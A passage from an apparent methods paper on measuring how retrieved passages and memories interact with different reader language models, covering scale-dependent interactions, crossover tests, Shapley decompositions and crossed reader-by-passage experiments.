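Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, checked how well psychologists had absorbed Loftus's point. In a year of the journal *Psychology and Aging*, they found 66 significant interactions in designs with two factors with two levels each. They classed only four as nonremovable, and in almost half of the cases the article reported too few tests to tell. None of the 14 introductory statistics textbooks they examined mentioned the problem.

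Wagenmakers and colleagues also add a category that matters for panels, the *borderline* interaction, in which two conditions appear to be exactly equal. In *MemoryTax*, for example, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-6 Luna both scored 43% with one memory store, but 66% and 71%, respectively, with the other. Equal scores stay equal under any rescaling, so if the 43% scores are truly equal, the interaction is nonremovable. But if Luna's true score with the first store is even slightly higher, some increasing function of the scores removes the interaction. A non-significant difference doesn't establish that the two scores are equal. They warn especially against relying on a condition that is too hard or too easy, because small differences are difficult to detect there.

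With two texts and two readers, comparing the sizes of the effects is a quick way to check whether the interaction can be removed by rescaling the scores. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, argue that the smallest of the three effects (text, reader and interaction) is always uninterpretable. When the interaction in the with-text scores is smaller than both the text effect and the reader effect, neither the texts nor the readers change order, so the interaction is removable. In larger tables, a single function must remove the interaction for every pair of texts and every pair of readers, and such a function may not exist even if there are no crossovers.

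Knowing the general shape of the curve also helps. Loftus shows that if scores rise more and more slowly with the underlying quantity, as they do near a ceiling, a difference that grows toward the high scores must also grow on the underlying scale. Only differences that shrink toward the high scores are ambiguous. In *MemoryTax*, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest with the better store and also gained the most from it. It improved by 2.10 logits, compared with 0.95 for GPT-4o-mini, so the readers still differ on the logit scale, and a ceiling can't explain the difference.

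### Which scale is the right one

A removable interaction can still matter. Wagenmakers and colleagues borrow an example from Loftus about a 100 km drive. Going from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, and going from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14. Someone who cares about arrival times should care about that difference, even though both changes are 10 km/h. Similarly, an operator who wants as many correct answers as possible should use percentage points, and a text that adds 15 points for one reader and 2.5 for another is more useful for the first. The scale becomes a problem when someone claims from this that the second reader makes worse use of the text.

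The theoretical argument for log-odds is that, by Bayes' rule, evidence of a fixed strength adds the same amount to the log-odds of a hypothesis, whatever its prior probability. But this applies to the probability of a single answer, whereas accuracy is an average over questions. Suppose a reader has a 99% chance of answering correctly on half of the questions and a 1% chance on the rest, so its accuracy is 50%. Adding 1 logit on every question raises its accuracy by only 1.2 points, because the reader was already almost certain to get each question right or wrong. The earlier figure of 23 points assumed a 50% chance on every question. If the log-odds model is to be justified by this argument, it has to describe individual questions rather than overall accuracy.

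### Floors, ceilings and the reader's starting point

A reader that already scores 97% can gain at most 3 points, so two texts can't differ much in how far they help it. Wagenmakers and colleagues regard floors and ceilings as the obvious cases of a general scale problem, which also arises with response times that are nowhere near a limit. Converting scores to logits doesn't fully solve the problem. The step from 98% to 99% is as large in logits as the step from 50% to 67%, yet on a test of 200 questions it amounts to two answers. A score of 100% has no finite logit. A few answers by strong readers can therefore produce large interactions on the logit scale.

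The starting point also limits what can happen on each question. A text can help only where the reader was wrong without it and hurt only where the reader was right. Let $a$ be the reader's accuracy without the text, $h$ the share of its wrong answers that the text corrects, and $d$ the share of its right answers that the text spoils. The gain is

$$(1-a)h-ad.$$

If a text corrects 20% of a reader's wrong answers ($h$) and spoils 10% of its right ones ($d$), a reader that starts at 50% accuracy gains 5 points, and one that starts at 90% loses 7. The rates are the same for both readers, but the stronger one has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to correct.

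This can produce a crossover. Suppose a second, more cautious text corrects 10% of wrong answers and spoils 2% of right ones, again for both readers. The weaker reader gains 4 points, compared with 5 from the first text, and the stronger reader loses 0.8 points, compared with 7. No rescaling of accuracy removes this crossover, and it matters to anyone choosing a text. But it isn't evidence that the readers process the texts differently, because a difference in their accuracy before reading is enough to produce it.

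We should therefore report help as a share of the answers that were wrong without the text, and harm as a share of those that were right. Yang and colleagues show how much this matters. Among pairs where the reader was right without the memory, memories that contained the answer to the task did harm in 12.5%, and randomly paired memories did harm in 14.5%. (Only 16 of these pairs had answer-bearing memories, so the study could have detected a harm rate there only if it was 44% or more.) The gap looks much larger if harm is counted as a share of the cases where the memory changed the result, which gives 2 of 52 for answer-bearing memories and 26 of 108 for random ones. But the reader had fewer right answers to lose in the answer-bearing pairs, because it was right without the memory in only 11.5% of them, compared with 20.5% of the random pairs. Answer-bearing memories did help more often,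 in 40.7% of the pairs where the reader was wrong beforehand, compared with 11.8% for random memories.

Conditional rates have their own weakness when answers vary between runs. A reader that guesses at random between two options will "lose" half of its right answers and "correct" half of its wrong ones, even if the text has no effect. Scoring a second set of no-text runs against the first in the same way shows how much change to expect from noise.

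### Sign flips without interaction

The additive simulations by Yang and colleagues concern signs rather than scales. In 20 trials, each with 200 memories and 8 tasks, the share of memories with a *sign flip* (help on one task, harm on another) ranged from 53.5% to 92.0% across five choices of the overall mean and the spreads of the effects. A memory's sign flips whenever some tasks have effects above a certain threshold and others below it, which happens easily with eight tasks.

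The same argument applies to readers. With additive gains $\mu+c_i+r_j$, text $i$ helps the readers whose effect $r_j$ is above $-(\mu+c_i)$ and harms the rest. Suppose the average gain is 1 point and reader effects are normal with a variance of 6, as in the example with six readers. Even without interaction or noise, a text with $c_i=0$ then has a 45% chance of helping at least one reader and harming at least one other if the panel has two readers, and a 92% chance if it has six. Flip rates therefore can't be compared between panels of different sizes.

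A flip is a crossover between the text and no text, so by Loftus's result it survives rescaling. It shows that the readers respond differently to having the text. But each reader might respond to every other text as it does to this one, in which case the difference is a reader effect. For example, some readers may do worse with any added text.

In an opposite flip, text A helps reader 1 and harms reader 2, while text B does the reverse. The two readers then rank A and B in opposite orders, which additive effects can't produce on any increasing scale. If effects are additive, then for any two texts, one harms every reader that the other harms. Checking for this nesting requires only the signs of the gains, so it doesn't depend on the scale, but noise can also break the pattern.

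A low flip rate doesn't rule out an interaction either. In Yang and colleagues' data, memories flipped less often than an additive model fitted to the same data predicted, but 84.8% of the pairs showed no change at all, so few could flip. When they repeated runs with the memory in different positions, the variation that the additive model could not explain was 8.5 times what the spread between runs would produce, which is strong evidence of an interaction between memory and task.

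### Tests and models of non-additivity

With repeated runs, the simplest test divides the interaction mean square by the noise mean square. In the example with 40 texts, the ratio is 45/18 = 2.5, far too high to be chance with 195 and 480 degrees of freedom. This test can detect any pattern of interaction on the chosen scale, but it doesn't show whether another scale would remove the interaction.

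A *mixed logistic model* tests whether an interaction remains in log-odds. It describes the probability of a right answer to each question separately, which avoids the averaging problem above. For text $i$, reader $j$ and task $t$,

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(\text{right})=b_{jt}+x\,[\mu+c_i+r_j+(cr)_{ij}+(ct)_{it}],$$

where $x$ is 1 with the text and 0 without it, and $b_{jt}$ is the reader's starting level on the task. The analyst treats the effects as random, fits the model with and without the term $(cr)_{ij}$, and compares the likelihoods. Twice the difference in log-likelihood follows roughly a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, except that the p-value should be halved because a variance can't be negative. With few readers, simulating from the model without the interaction is safer. The model copes with floors, ceilings and missing cells. If the interaction variance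 is near zero, the interaction in points was probably due to the scale. If it isn't, the interaction may still be removable on some scale other than log-odds.

Tukey's test of 1949 looks for one particular pattern and needs only one run per cell. It asks whether the differences between texts grow or shrink in proportion to the reader effect, as they would if strong readers were near a ceiling. The steps are to estimate the text effects $\hat c_i$ and reader effects $\hat r_j$, multiply them together for each cell, and measure how much of the interaction these products explain:

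$$SS_{\text{Tukey}}=\frac{\left(\sum_{i,j}\hat c_i\,\hat r_j\,s_{ij}\right)^2}{\sum_i\hat c_i^2\,\sum_j\hat r_j^2}.$$

The analyst then compares this single degree of freedom with the mean square of what is left of the interaction.

In the 3 × 3 example, texts A and C alone have an interaction sum of squares of 7. Tukey's term accounts for 6.95 of it, which is the part that log-odds removed. With text B included, the interaction sum of squares is 118, and the term accounts for only 7. Text B's content effect is zero, so its products with the reader effects are all zero and the test can't detect its crossover. A large Tukey term is therefore mainly a reason to try another scale. Effects may still fail to add when the term is small. The test should use with-text scores rather than gains, because only the scores show how close a reader is to the ceiling. With gains, the term for texts A and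 C would account for 0.14 of the 7.

Agronomists have a more flexible model for trials that grow many crop varieties in many places. The *additive main effects and multiplicative interaction* model, or AMMI, first fits the additive effects and then splits the remaining table into a sum of products:

$$(cr)_{ij}\approx\lambda_1u_{i1}v_{j1}+\lambda_2u_{i2}v_{j2}+\dots$$

Each product gives every text a score $u$ and every reader a score $v$, and a text does unusually well with a reader when the two scores have the same sign. The scores come from the singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation that makes each product in turn explain as much as possible of what remains in the table. Unlike Tukey's products, they don't depend on the main effects, so AMMI can find the pattern that Tukey's test missed. In the 3 × 3 table, one product explains 99.9% of the interaction, and reader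 1's score has the opposite sign to those of readers 2 and 3. On a real panel, this could reveal groups of readers that respond alike. But the decomposition always finds a leading pattern, even in pure noise, so the analyst should check that including the pattern improves predictions for runs left out of the fit.

AMMI doesn't test whether the order of two texts really reverses. We can test this by adapting a likelihood ratio test that Gail and Simon published in 1985 for clinical trials. It tests whether a treatment benefits some groups of patients and harms others, as opposed to giving a benefit that varies only in size. The null hypothesis is that no two groups have true effects of opposite sign. The test adds up $(D_j/SE_j)^2$ separately for the positive and the negative estimates, where $D_j$ is the estimated effect in group $j$ and $SE_j$ is its standard error, and compares the smaller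 total with a critical value. At the 5% level, the critical value is 2.71 for two groups, 4.23 for three and 7.48 for six.

The meaning of the result depends on how $D_j$ is defined. SAS's *The FREQ Procedure*, the manual page for a widely used implementation, defines it as a difference between two proportions. If those are the reader's accuracies with and without a text, a significant result establishes a sign flip, which additive effects can also produce. To test for a crossover between texts, $D_j$ must be reader $j$'s score with text A minus its score with text B. In the 3 × 3 table these differences are −6, +8 and +7. With a standard error of 3 points each, the negative side totals $(6/3)^2=4.0$ and the positive side totals $(8/3)^2+(7/3)^2=12.6$. The smaller total is just below the critical value of 4.23, so the evidence for a crossover isn't significant, even though two of the three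 differences are convincing on their own.

The test needs good evidence in both directions, so it often misses real crossovers. Its critical values also assume that the estimates are independent, but readers on a panel usually answer the same questions. One can check the effect of this by resampling whole questions, keeping all readers' answers to each question together. With 40 texts there are 780 pairs, so someone who searches them all for crossovers should confirm any finding on fresh runs.

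### Human readers and the coherence of a text

The best-known case in human readers of an interaction between a text and its reader's knowledge comes from *Are Good Texts Always Better?* (McNamara, Kintsch and colleagues, 1996), which compared four versions of a biology text. The versions varied in how clearly each sentence connected to the next and, separately, in how clearly the passages related to the overall topic. Students who knew little about the subject learned more from a coherent version, while those who knew a lot did better with the least coherent one. The proposed reason is that gaps in the text made knowledgeable students work out the missing connections, so they remembered more deeply, while students without the background knowledge couldn't fill the gaps.

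This is a crossover, so no rescaling of the test scores could remove it, but it did depend on the test. Knowledgeable students did better with the less coherent text mainly on inference questions, problem solving and a keyword-sorting task. This advantage was not expected on free recall or on questions about what the text stated. A different test can order the texts differently because it measures something else, which rescaling the same scores does not do.

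The crossover is also less consistent than the original result suggests. Long, Wilson and colleagues (2006), in *Assessing Text Representations With Recognition*, identify three patterns in the results of McNamara's group on tests of deeper understanding. In some comparisons, coherence had no effect. In others, knowledgeable readers did better with the less coherent text and other readers showed no difference, which is the borderline case described above. Only the third pattern is a full crossover. In their own experiments, which used synopses of *Star Trek* episodes, knowledge and coherence interacted in their effect on whether readers consciously recollected a sentence, but not on whether it merely seemed familiar.

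A larger study did not find the interaction. In *Revisiting the Reverse Cohesion Effect*, McCarthy, Steinberg and colleagues (2020) gave 511 high-school students a reading assessment on ecosystems or women's suffrage, in either a more cohesive or a less cohesive version. They fitted mixed models with random effects for students and questions, adding reading skill, then knowledge, then the interaction between cohesion and knowledge. Adding the interaction did not significantly improve the fit for either topic (p = 0.87 and p = 0.33). They suggest that their edits may have had little bearing on the questions, or that the structure of the assessment helped students make the connections anyway. The result suggests that the crossover depends on the material and the test, though it doesn't refute the original finding.

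McCarthy and colleagues gave each student only one version, and so did Long and colleagues, because the more coherent stories would have supplied background for the others. Such experiments can show that two groups of readers differ on average, but not which version suits a particular person. A language model can read both versions from the same starting state, so a crossed panel can compare them for each reader.

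### Reporting a crossover

Once there is good evidence of a crossover, reporting the panel mean isn't enough. The clearest report gives each text's gain for each reader, with an interval. For a large panel, results are easier to follow by group, for example readers who score low without the text and readers who score high without it. The analyst should choose the groups in advance or confirm them on new data, because groups chosen to fit a pattern will always show it.

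Each text's lowest gain for any reader should be reported alongside its mean gain. In the 3 × 3 table, the lowest gains are 8, 1 and 3 points for texts A, B and C. Text B has a higher mean gain than text C, but its lowest gain is smaller. However, the lowest of several noisy estimates is biased downward. If six readers all have the same true gain and each estimate has a standard error of 2 points, the lowest estimate will be about 2.5 points too low on average. Re-estimating the gain of the lowest-scoring reader from a fresh set of runs corrects this bias.

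It also helps to report how much the mean gain would rise if each reader got its best text instead of all readers getting the same one. Text A is the best single choice in the table, with a mean gain of 10 points. Giving text B to reader 1 and text A to the other two would raise the mean to 12, a benefit of 2 points. Without crossovers the benefit is zero, however large the interaction, because the same text is best for every reader. Estimating the benefit also requires separate runs, because picking each reader's best text from noisy scores exaggerates it.

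## Theory: what a Shapley split does with the interaction

Suppose a team replaces both the text and the reader in a system, and the score rises from 40 to 80. A *Shapley split* divides this 40-point gain into two numbers, one for the new text and one for the new reader. It has no separate number for the interaction, so those two numbers include it.

Here are invented scores for all four combinations:

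| | Weak reader | Strong reader |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old text | 40 | 60 |
| New text | 44 | 80 |

If the team changes the text first, the text adds 4 points and the reader then adds 36. If it changes the reader first, the reader adds 20 and the text then adds 20. The Shapley split averages the two orders, which gives the text 12 points and the reader 28. The new text added 4 points for the old reader and 20 for the new one, so the 12 points don't match its effect for either reader.

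### Why each factor gets half of the interaction

Lloyd Shapley proposed the method in 1953 for dividing what a team earns among its members. Let $v(S)$ be the improvement when only the factors in the set $S$ change, so that $v(\text{content})=4$, $v(\text{reader})=20$ and $v(\text{both})=40$. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, list four conditions that a fair division should meet:

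- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to the total.
- *Symmetry*: two factors get equal shares if they add the same amount to every set of other factors.
- *Dummy*: a factor that never adds anything gets nothing.
- *Additivity*: if $v$ is the sum of two functions, each factor's share is the sum of its shares under the two.

These conditions determine the answer. Call the effect of the text alone $a$, the effect of the reader alone $b$, and the interaction $I=v(\text{both})-a-b=40-4-20=16$. Then $v$ is a sum of three parts: $a$ appears whenever the text changes, $b$ appears whenever the reader changes, and $I$ appears only when both change. The reader adds nothing to the first part, so content gets all of $a$, and for the same reason the reader gets all of $b$. In the third part neither factor adds anything alone, so symmetry gives them equal shares of $I$. By additivity,

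$$\phi_{\text{content}}=a+\tfrac{I}{2}=4+8=12,\qquad \phi_{\text{reader}}=b+\tfrac{I}{2}=20+8=28.$$

The equal division comes from the symmetry condition. Game theorists also use weighted Shapley values, which drop that condition. A weight of three quarters for content would give 16 and 24, and no one could show from the four scores that this split is wrong.

Biewen (2012), in *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects*, objects to dividing the interaction at all. He argues that if two people can achieve something only together, it makes no sense to ask what percentage each contributed. An encrypted text and a reader with the key are an example. If they add 40 points together and nothing separately, the Shapley split credits each with 20. It also credits each with 20 when each adds 20 points independently of the other.

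In the two-by-two table, content's 12 points are also the average of its effects for the two readers, (4 + 20)/2. This equals the difference between the texts' panel averages, 62 and 50, and is reasonable to report. But the split doesn't show how much the effect varies between readers. Scores of 40, 52, 68 and 80 contain no interaction, yet they give the same split, with 12 points for content and 28 for reader.

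### Changing the reference text or reader

The split doesn't depend on the order of the changes, but it does depend on where they start. Add a middle reader that scores 55 with the old text and 71 with the new one, and suppose the weak and strong readers score 30 and 45 without any text:

| From | To | Total | Content | Reader |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old text, weak reader | New text, strong reader | 40 | 12 (30%) | 28 (70%) |
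| Old text, middle reader | New text, strong reader | 25 | 18 (72%) | 7 (28%) |
| No text, weak reader | New text, strong reader | 50 | 24.5 (49%) | 25.5 (51%) |
| Old text, strong reader | New text, weak reader | −16 | 12 (−75%) | −28 (175%) |

Content's share rises from 30% to 72% when the starting point is the middle reader instead of the weak one, although the texts are the same. Percentages are not meaningful when the two parts have opposite signs, as in the last row.

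Splitting gains instead of scores changes the percentages again. In the first row, the gain goes from 10 to 35. Content still gets 12 points because the no-text scores cancel, but the reader gets only 13, so content's percentage rises from 30% to 48%.

The *MemoryTax* scores show the same problem in real data. Claude Opus 5.5 with its own memory store scored 44 points higher in accuracy than GPT-4o-mini with its own. A Shapley split attributes 32.5 of those points to the stores and 11.5 to the readers. But the two models differed by 2 points with the weaker store and by 21 with the better one, so 11.5 matches neither difference.

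A model's share can also shift when memory is added to a system. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), the players are models of different sizes, and a model's Shapley value is its average contribution to the group's accuracy. Adding memory consistently lowered the value of the largest, 32-billion-parameter model and generally raised the values of the smaller ones. Removing a model from the group also removed it from the jury and the memory bank, so the shift doesn't reflect reading alone. A small model could earn credit for what it stored as well as for how it used the stored text.

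### Splitting variance

The same method can divide the variance of gains across many texts and readers. Owen proposed this in 2014, and Song, Nelson and Staum (2016), in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*, named the resulting shares *Shapley effects*. The value of a set of factors $u$ is now the variance it explains, that is, how much the expected gain varies with those factors:

$$v(u)=\operatorname{Var}\big(E[g\mid u]\big).$$

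If the variance components are 4 for content, 3 for readers and 9 for the interaction, with no noise, the total variance is 16. Learning the text explains 4 if we learn it first, and 13 if we already know the reader, which explains the other 3. The Shapley split averages 4 and 13 to get 8.5, so content receives 53% of the variance, although only 25% (4/16) comes from content effects common to all readers.

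When texts and readers vary independently, as in a crossed design, a theorem that Owen and Prieur reproduce gives the general rule. Each component is divided equally among the factors it involves, so

$$\phi_c=\sigma_c^2+\tfrac12\sigma_{cr}^2=8.5,\qquad \phi_r=\sigma_r^2+\tfrac12\sigma_{cr}^2=7.5.$$

If all of the variance of 16 came from the interaction, content would still receive 50% of it. A large Shapley effect for content is therefore not evidence that some texts are better than others for readers in general.

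The score split and the variance split can give different percentages for the same table. If the four scores in the first table are the whole population and equally common, their variance is 248, of which 36 comes from content, 196 from readers and 16 from the interaction. Content gets its own 36 plus half of the interaction's 16, which is 44/248, or 18% of the variance, compared with 30% of the change from 40 to 80. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024) treat the two splits as Shapley values of different functions, a local one for a single change and a global one for variance. A paper that reports a Shapley percentage needs to state whether it divided a score change or the variance.

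### When the text depends on the reader

In ordinary use, a reader's own search component may choose its texts, so texts and readers no longer vary independently. Suppose text A gives a gain of 10 points and text B a gain of 0, whoever reads them. Two readers run equally often, but reader 1 reads A in 90% of its runs and reader 2 reads B in 90% of its runs. The variance of the gains is 25, and the text explains all of it. But knowing the reader alone explains 16, because it reveals which text was probably in use. The Shapley effects are

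$$\phi_c=\tfrac12\big[25+(25-16)\big]=17,\qquad \phi_r=\tfrac12\big[16+(25-25)\big]=8.$$

The Shapley split gives the reader 32% of the variance even though the reader has no effect. Owen and Prieur derive the general case, in which a variable with no effect still receives a share if it is correlated with one that has an effect. If each reader reads only its own text, the text and the reader receive equal shares whatever caused the gains, because knowing either one identifies the other.

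The older measures do no better here. The *first-order effect* is what a factor explains alone, and the *total effect* is what it explains when added last. In this example the first-order effects are 25 and 16, which add up to 164% of the variance. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) also warns about this overcount. Content's total effect is only 9, less than its first-order effect. Song and colleagues conclude that the two measures can mislead when factors are dependent, even if analysts use them together. Shapley effects remain positive and add up to the total variance, but they measure how well each factor predicts gains in the data as collected.

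When the factors are dependent, we also can't say that content's share contains half the interaction, because there is no single agreed way to divide variance into individual and interaction effects (*Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, 2021).

Missing combinations make this worse. Suppose the strong reader never sees the new text, and the other three cells of the first table are equally common. The Shapley effects are then 7% for content and 93% for the reader. These percentages would be the same whether the new text scored 80 or 20 with the strong reader, because that cell isn't in the data. Owen and Prieur count it as an advantage that the method still works when some combinations never occur, but the missing score may be the one that matters to someone choosing a text.

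### Keeping the interaction separate

Biewen instead proposes reporting the effect of each change alone and then the interaction, which in the example gives 4 + 20 + 16 = 40. These three numbers and the starting score are enough to recover the whole table. He proves that changing one factor at a time gives the same answer in every order only if all interactions are zero. In the example, content's contribution differs between the two orders by 16 points, the size of the interaction.

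The separate terms also depend on the starting point. If we start from the new text and strong reader and measure back, the text accounts for 20 points, the reader for 36 and the interaction for −16. The Shapley split avoids choosing a starting point by taking the midpoint of each term's two values.

Economists face the same choice in explaining wage gaps. The *Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition* attributes part of the gap between, for example, men's and women's average wages to characteristics such as education, and part to differences in what each group earns for the same characteristics. *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models* (Jann, 2008) describes a three-fold version with an interaction term and a two-fold version without one. If texts correspond to characteristics and readers to the pay for those characteristics, the three-fold version gives 4 + 20 + 16 with one side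 as the baseline and 20 + 36 − 16 with the other.

The two-fold version values the difference in characteristics at a chosen reference rate, which here means choosing a reference reader:

| Reference | Content | Reader |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weak reader | 4 | 36 |
| Strong reader | 20 | 20 |
| Equal mix of both | 12 | 28 |
| Three quarters weak, one quarter strong | 8 | 32 |

Reimers proposed the equal mix in 1983, and with two factors it is the same as the Shapley split. Cotton proposed in 1988 to weight the groups by size, as in the last row. If three quarters of a system's runs use the weak reader, switching texts will raise its average score by 8 points, less than the 12 points the Shapley split gives.

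A crossed panel also has the advantage that all four scores are measured. In a wage study, nobody observes what women would earn if they had men's characteristics but kept their own rates of pay, so economists estimate it with a regression. Jann warns that the part of the wage gap usually attributed to discrimination also reflects differences the data don't record.

Jann was also astonished that most studies gave no standard errors. Standard errors matter here because the interaction is harder to estimate than the shares. If the four scores have independent standard errors of 3 points, content's share of 12 has a standard error of 3 and the interaction of 16 has a standard error of 6.

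A third possibility is to keep the Shapley shares and add a measure of interaction beside them. Grabisch and Roubens (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, observe that a player's Shapley value gives no information about how players interact. Their *Shapley interaction index* for two players $i$ and $j$ averages the following difference over the sets $S$ of other players:

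$$v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S).$$

With only a text and a reader, $S$ is empty and the index is 40 − 4 − 20 = 16. The full report is 12 for content, 28 for the reader and an interaction index of 16. The index can't be added to the two shares because they already contain the 16. Rabitti and Borgonovo's *A Shapley–Owen Index for Interaction Quantification* extends the idea to variance. For two independent factors, the same calculation gives the interaction component, 16 − 4 − 3 = 9.

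When there are more than two players, averaging over the others can hide an interaction between two of them. For example, if a change of task is the third player, and the text–reader interaction is +16 on the old task and −16 on the new one, the text–reader interaction index is zero.

### What the split predicts for a new reader

The Shapley split suits dividing a total because its parts add up to that total, it treats both factors alike, and it doesn't depend on the order in which the analyst removes them. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, note that the parts in other decompositions need not add up to the whole and often depend on that order. If one team supplied the new text and another the new reader, and they have to share a bonus for the 40 points, splitting it 12 to 28 is defensible.

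But a rule for sharing credit need not predict anything about another reader. Three different populations have Shapley effects of 8.5 for content and 7.5 for readers. Suppose that, in each, a text is 10 points ahead of the average text with one reader, again without noise:

| Content component | Reader component | Interaction component | Content's Shapley effect | Expected lead with a new reader |
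|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8.5 | 7.5 | 0 | 53% | 10 points |
| 4 | 3 | 9 | 53% | 3.1 points |
| 1 | 0 | 15 | 53% | 0.6 points |

The expected lead is $10\,\sigma_c^2/(\sigma_c^2+\sigma_{cr}^2)$, the same calculation as for the generalizability coefficient. It can range from almost 0 to the full 10 while the Shapley split stays the same. Predicting how a text will do with other readers therefore requires separate values for $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_{cr}^2$.

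The score split is no better for this purpose. If the weak and strong readers were a random sample from a normal population, the new text's average advantage of 12 points would have a standard error of 8 with one degree of freedom, so the 95% interval would run from about −90 to 114.

### Shapley values for passages in one reader's context

Several systems from 2026 use Shapley values for a different purpose. The players are passages or memories in the same context, and the reader stays fixed. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MeClear*, use them to find memories that cause an agent to fail. If $v(S)$ is the agent's expected score with the set of memories $S$, memory $i$ out of $K$ gets

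$$\psi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(K-|S|-1)!}{K!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

its average effect when memories enter the context in random order.

The Shapley value helps with redundant memories, which the leave-one-out baseline misses. If two memories contain the same false claim, either one alone lowers the score by 20 points, and having both lowers it no further, then leave-one-out gives each a value of zero, while the Shapley value gives each −10. Yang, Sun and colleagues planted such pairs in 285 test cases. Deleting the memories leave-one-out identified restored the right answer in 6.3% of cases. *MeClear*, which also checks that a deletion works before accepting it, restored it in 68.4%.

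Shapley values don't distinguish between different reasons passages depend on each other. In the earlier examples, one pair of documents both stated an answer worth 100 points, and another pair each supplied half of it. Each document gets a Shapley value of 50 in both cases. The pairwise difference that Grabisch and Roubens use is −100 for the duplicates and +100 for the complementary pair, so it distinguishes the two cases.

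All of the *MeClear* results come from one task agent, Kimi-k2.6. *MemLens* (2026) likewise defines a memory's value for one query, and *Dual-Grained Agent Memory and Shapley Context Attribution for Multimodal Agentic Learner* (2026) measures the value of stored rules on one frozen model. Yang, Sun and colleagues state that whether a memory is harmful depends on the query, the other memories, the agent and the scoring rule. Results from a single agent can't show how much a memory's value depends on the agent.

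One could find out by repeating the calculation for several readers with the same question and passages. This gives a table of passages by readers, which can be decomposed into content, reader and interaction as before. Each reader's column adds up to its total gain from the whole context. Because Shapley values are additive, a passage's average value across readers equals its Shapley value for the panel's average score. The table could show that a passage helps some readers and harms others in the same context, which a comparison of whole contexts would miss.

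Differences between readers would still need interpreting, because they can reflect which facts each reader can supply without the context. Suppose the answer requires facts A and B, each in its own passage. For a reader that can supply neither fact, each passage has a Shapley value of 50. For a reader that can already supply A, passage A has a value of 0 and passage B a value of 100. Both gain 100 points from the context and may combine facts equally well. *Beyond Relevance* (2026) distinguishes usefulness that is specific to a model from usefulness that depends on the other passages. Shapley values mix the two here, and scoring each reader on each passage alone would help to separate them.

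Sampling error also limits the comparison. In one *MeClear* example, adding either of two paraphrases of the same wrong date to the original context halved the agent's score, and so did adding both. Their Shapley values, estimated from 16 random orders, were −0.094 and −0.219. A gap that size between two readers would be weak evidence that they differ. With five passages there are only 32 subsets, so one can run them all for every reader instead of sampling orders. Logs from ordinary use are a poor substitute. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) notes that a deployed agent has only the combinations that occurred.

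### Which claims each result supports

For the examples above, the results support these statements:

| Result | Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Effects by reader: 4 and 20 | "The new text scores 4 points higher with the weak reader and 20 higher with the strong one." | "The new text adds about 12 points for any reader." |
| Separate interaction: 16 | "Switching texts adds 16 points more for the strong reader than for the weak one." | "The strong reader makes better use of texts in general." |
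| Shapley split of scores: 12 and 28 | "Averaged equally over these two readers, the new text scores 12 points higher." | "The new text caused 30% of the improvement." |
| Content component: 4 of 16 | "Differences between texts that are common to all readers contribute 25% of the variance." | "A text keeps 25% of its lead with a new reader." (It keeps 31% on average.) |
| Shapley effect of content: 8.5 of 16 | "Knowing the text explains 53% of the variance, averaged over learning it before and after the reader." | "53% of the variance comes from texts that are better for everyone." |
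| Passage's Shapley value: 50 | "For this reader, question and set of passages, the passage adds 50 points on average over all orders." | "Deleting the passage would cost 50 points." |

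## Experiments that cross retrieved passages with readers

Retrieved passages suit a crossed design because a search engine can return the same list for every reader model. Two recent studies, one with four readers and one with nine, gave every reader the same passages, and both concluded that a passage's usefulness depends heavily on the reader. Their data also contain a sizeable content effect, and some of the apparent dependence on the reader comes from how the passages were chosen and scored.

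### Passages chosen separately for four models

Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They call a passage useful for a reader if the reader scores higher on a question with the passage than with no text. Each answer is scored as right or wrong, so the reader must answer wrongly without the passage and correctly with it.

They tested the top 20 search results one at a time to find each reader's useful set, and then let every reader answer from its own set and from the other models' sets. The table gives the accuracy of the three smaller models on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries:

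| Passages provided | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 36.2% | 24.7% | 30.4% |
| All top 20 results | 58.1% | 58.4% | 60.7% |
| Marked as evidence by humans | 70.5% | 67.3% | 71.6% |
| Useful for Llama 3.1-8B | **76.2%** | 55.0% | 60.9% |
| Useful for Qwen3-8B | 65.9% | **74.6%** | 66.8% |
| Useful for Qwen3-14B | 65.5% | 60.6% | **76.8%** |
| Useful for Qwen3-32B | 64.4% | 58.1% | 65.2% |

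Each reader did best with its own passages, next best with the human-marked ones, and worse with those of any other model. Zhang and colleagues found the same order on two other sets of questions when they added the human-marked passages to the pool of candidates. With search results alone, the order had an exception on questions from Bing's search logs, where Qwen3-32B scored 70.0% with its own passages and 70.7% with the human-marked ones.

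The table shows that useful passages partly transfer between models, so the paper's conclusion that they do not transfer is too strong. Llama gains 40 points from its own passages and 28 to 30 from the other models'. Across the three readers, another model's passages give 61% to 78% of the gain from the reader's own. They also beat the full list of 20 results in seven of the nine cases.

### Why a model's own passages win

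Each model's set was chosen and then scored on the same questions. Llama's useful passages are defined as the ones with which it had already answered correctly, so it is unsurprising that Llama answers correctly with them again.

An invented example shows how large this advantage can be. Suppose each question has two passages, no reader can answer without a passage, and each reader has an independent 50% chance of answering correctly with each one. No reader does better with any particular kind of passage. Each reader will have at least one useful passage for 75% of the questions, so it will score 75% with its own set. With another reader's set, it will correctly answer half of the questions for which that reader had a useful passage and none of the rest, for a score of 37.5%. These results would repeat exactly at temperature 0, so they would count as interaction on these questions, but they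 would not help choose passages for the same readers on new questions.

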